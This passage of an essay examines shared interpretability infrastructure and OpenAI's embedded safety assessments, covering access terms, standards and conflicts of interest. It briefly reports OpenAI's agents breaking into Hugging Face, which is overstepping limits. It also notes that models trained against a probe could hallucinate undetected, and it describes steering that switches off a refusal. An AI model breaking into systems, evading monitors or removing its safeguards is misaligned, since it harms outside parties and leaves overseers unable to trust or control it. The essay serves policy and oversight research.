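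Neuronpedia makes a simpler kind of check easy, because its feature pages have permanent links that papers can cite and readers can follow. Neuronpedia's *Decode*, a fundraising page for the site and related tools, says the code and data have an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them.

Rerunning the same script on the same host repeats any mistake in the host's software. A matching result shows that the original researchers reported their output correctly, but showing that the output was right requires running the experiment on different software. The need for reruns is therefore a good reason to publish materials in a common format, but a weaker reason to put every experiment on one service.

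### Instruments outside the developer's control

Outside assessors have mostly worked with what a model writes. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's support included access to the model through an interface, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include activations (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

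Written reasoning may also become less informative. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token of reasoning. If more of the computation happens between tokens, assessors have more reason to read activations directly.

An assessor who relies on the developer's probe also relies on the developer's choice of training examples, layer and threshold. Bringing a separate probe avoids this, but the developer still supplies the model and could, in principle, rotate its residual stream to make that probe useless. Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect by accident. An assessor therefore needs labeled examples for checking the probe on the spot, permission to refit it, and a cryptographic hash of the parameter file to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

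The case for independence would be stronger with better evidence that tools for inspecting model internals improve audits. In *AuditBench*, most of these tools helped little. This result supports giving assessors enough access to test the tools, but it does not yet justify requiring any particular one.

### Who runs the present services

The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF to support academic experiments on large open-weight models. Bau describes NDIF as a neutral host and a pilot whose standards companies or regulators could later use. In the long term, he plans a network of several providers, some with technical protections for closed models. Europe has a counterpart, eDIF.

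Neuronpedia began as a project by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Its supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic. A separate organisation, Ashgro, receives donations on the project's behalf. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, which are also available through an API. It doesn't train most of the SAEs it displays, so its coverage depends on what universities, companies and individual researchers contribute.

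Goodfire is a commercial alternative. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Ember, its platform for reading and steering models from different developers. Anthropic invested in that round. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter includes a public purpose alongside profit, but customers and investors still pay for the work.

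NDIF already provides computing power, Neuronpedia provides a catalogue, and Goodfire provides specialists and software under contract. None of them gives the public a standing right to examine a closed model.

### What a shared system would have to standardize

Two groups need more than shared software names to exchange results. The table lists a minimum for each item, along with existing work that a standard could build on.

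| Item | What a standard would specify | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Hook names | The exact vector, including whether it comes before or after normalisation | TransformerLens and interp-engine |
| Input sets | Fixed texts, chat formatting and an ID for each text | The image collections in SEMASIA |
| Activation formats | Number type, order of dimensions, and the text behind each row | SEMASIA's rows of IDs, labels and activations |
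| Feature labels | The label, who or what wrote it, and tests of its accuracy | Neuronpedia's feature pages |
| Version records | Model, tokenizer, engine, compression and settings | Version histories kept by software libraries |
| Validation tests | Reference outputs and the largest acceptable difference | nnterp's loading tests and interp-engine's comparisons |

Input sets need particular care because tokenizers differ. In "The cat slept because it was tired," one tokenizer might keep "slept" whole and another might split it into "sle" and "pt". A record labeled "token 3" then refers to different text in each model. If records instead identify each token by the position of its last character, software can pair "slept" with "pt" because both end at character 13.

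Developers might train on a public input set, either deliberately or because it appears in text from the web, and the model's activations on those inputs would then no longer be typical. A shared system would therefore need one public set for reproducing results and another that assessors keep private and replace from time to time.

The standard should require testing labels on closely related texts as well as random ones, so that overly broad labels don't pass. The record should also keep the passages each label is based on, so that someone can write a better label later.

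Validation tests have to allow for rounding. A host could run the same texts through the reference software several times, with different batch sizes, to measure how much rounding alone changes the numbers. An engine would fail if its numbers differed from the reference's by much more than that. A second test could use a small artificial network with known features to catch errors in the reference itself.

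### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Closed models pose a harder problem because their developers decide who gets access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations that would work inside the company.

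ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI also linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

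| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, subject to redactions |
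| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models, subject to redactions |

Goodfire has the role most directly concerned with activations. According to a summary of the company's announcement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to follow training runs, investigate unexpected behavior and help improve alignment. They will have access to internal signals from training and will look for problems that conventional monitoring misses, work that Goodfire calls model forensics. Goodfire plans to publish some of its results over time.

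Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of this assessment the vaguest of the four, since nobody has defined "deep access". According to the newsletter thezvi, the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The arrangement may still make the models safer, because the people who receive the findings can change the training. But it gives the public little assurance that Goodfire will report an unwelcome finding.

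The other assessors have published more about their limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit, will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff, who will see raw reasoning, past transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff may use some of their own tools. The terms don't mention activations.

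The assessor with the clearest mandate to read activations reports mainly to OpenAI. Transluce will write for the public, but it has no stated right to read activations and can't publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, would learn of a serious problem in an unreleased model, but the public would not.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can state publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and will list which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the conditions of its work. A team of six will carry out that work over four months. According to thezvi, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just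 because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

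The scope is also narrow, since METR will study one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that the ideal would be access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The newsletter thezvi objects that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

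OpenAI replied, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can request conversations with other employees, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but the pilot still falls short of the access Altman promised.

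A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI makes access to staff more important. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety employees. Two of them say their contact with outside safety organisations counted against them, and one had been responsible for coordinating with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns. Understanding AI notes that the remaining employees can't easily tell which account is right. Some may decide talking to an assessor isn't worth the risk, and an activation reading won't replace what they know about missing tests or ignored warnings.

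Shared tools could also help assessors who have little time. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, Mother Jones reports. They delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. If an assessor with six weeks has to spend two of them writing adapters and fitting probes, only four are left for the rest of the assessment.

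### Can a host keep a closed model secret?

Developers might fear that a shared service would let users steal their models. Bau proposes limiting how much data leaves the host. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 2-terabyte model would use their entire allowance for 200 days, giving the host plenty of time to notice.

Users could also try to work out parameters from activations, but the limit covers at least the simplest case. A model's last step multiplies the normalised activation by the head matrix to get the scores. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a user can solve for this matrix by saving 4,096 suitable normalised activations and all their scores. That means saving 4,096 × 128,000 scores, which is as many numbers as the matrix contains. At 2 bytes each, the scores take up about 1 gigabyte, so the user downloads no less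 data than by downloading the matrix itself.

Design secrets are harder to protect. A single activation reveals the model's width, and the list of hook points can reveal whether the model has experts or several residual streams. A host could hide these details by returning only finished measurements, such as a probe's accuracy. Those measurements would be enough to test a specific claim, but a researcher looking for an unknown problem needs to see much more.

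OpenAI brings the assessors to a secure environment on its own site. This protects the company's secrets better than remote access, but other researchers can't rerun the work. Some loss of reproducibility is probably unavoidable for closed models, but a second team of assessors could repeat the most important results under the same conditions.

### Steering can remove safeguards

A tool that changes activations can also switch off a refusal, so the same edit can be used for safety testing or misuse. Jiralerspong and Bricken switched off a refusal by subtracting GPT-OSS's copyright feature. Goodfire presents this ability as useful for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and has worked on this with the company Haize Labs.

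Anyone with the hardware can already edit the activations of an open-weight model, so a shared service only makes this more convenient. Bau argues that hosted access is safer than releasing parameters, because a host can withdraw access later. Stability AI couldn't recall the parameters of its image generator Stable Diffusion after publishing them, even though people were using the model to make child sexual abuse material.

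A host of closed models could let approved assessors steer the models, log every edit, and return scores instead of generated text when the text could be dangerous. This would be a better compromise than permitting only reading, which would prevent researchers from testing whether a direction affects the output.

### What if one company pays, or buys the supplier?

Anthropic develops models, supports Neuronpedia, and created two of the site's featured tools, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. This gives it influence over what researchers learn to use, but there is little sign so far that it determines which results appear on the site. For example, Neuronpedia lists *AxBench*, whose title states that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering, although SAEs are central to the site and to Anthropic's research.

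The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while trying to understand the summer's security breaches. According to IT之家's summary, Goodfire's management thought the company could create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers. The summary also reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, or 2% of that year's $50 million round.

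The possibility of a sale matters more than the small stake. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic and Google would have had to either give a competitor's subsidiary access to their models or find another supplier. Even as an independent company, Goodfire has an incentive to keep large developers as customers, which could make it reluctant to publish findings that would damage them.

Open licences reduce this dependence because another group can copy the software and continue the work, but GPUs and staff still need funding. NDIF has a similar weakness because a government agency can end its funding. Several funders with fixed multi-year commitments would be safer than one, especially if the service could survive the loss of any one developer's money.

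The same reasoning suggests different operators for different jobs. A publicly funded host suits open-weight models, where the main obstacle is computing power. A nonprofit can maintain the catalogue, as Neuronpedia does. For closed models, the developer will probably insist on using its own machines, but an outside assessor could choose the tools, keep the test examples private and control the report. Industry could pay through a common fund, so an assessor's income doesn't depend on the company under review.

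### One error in every result

Suppose three groups check the same finding with separate software, and each program has an independent 5% chance of an error that produces a false confirmation. All three groups will get a false confirmation about once in 8,000 cases. If they use the same program, this will happen about once in 20. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence but may be little stronger than the result of one experiment.

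Errors in a shared system can also come to light sooner because more people use it, and one repair reaches everybody. But comparisons between engines, like Lin's, work best when the engines don't share code, and TransformerLens's move to the Hugging Face code leaves researchers with one fewer independent engine. A shared host should therefore support at least two engines and keep version records that allow it to identify every published result affected by a newly discovered bug.

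Sharing a probe creates another risk if developers train against it. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss a technique for reducing hallucinations. A probe detects them, and developers use its output both to steer the running model and as a reward during further training. Critics worry that the model will learn to hallucinate in ways the probe doesn't detect. Auditors using the same probe from a public catalogue could then miss those hallucinations too.

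The catalogue can still publish probes for research and record which models were trained against them, but assessors also need private probes. A company that supplies both the training signal and the later check should have to disclose this, and someone else should provide the check.

### Standards that outlive their methods

A standard written in 2024 might well have required an SAE reading in every audit. Auditors would have had to keep producing one even after Google DeepMind's team turned away from SAEs and after NLAs did better in an auditing game.

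Data formats can preserve old assumptions in the same way. McGrath describes a shift in research from separate features towards the more complicated shapes that concepts form in activation space. A format that stores one direction per feature couldn't describe the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small, which needs at least two directions. A format that stores one vector per token and layer has a similar problem with DeepSeek V4, which has four residual streams.

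This is a good reason to delay standards for methods, but researchers could agree now to record the model, software, texts and hook point, since those records will be useful whichever method turns out best. Without version records, researchers will keep producing results that nobody can reliably rerun. Feature formats should allow several directions and include version numbers. Rules about which tool an audit must use should wait until the tools have passed tests on flaws that their designers didn't know about.

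Assessors can also start using a common standard now to report their working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, and Transluce plans to follow it when describing the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare how much access each one had before deciding how much weight to give its conclusions.
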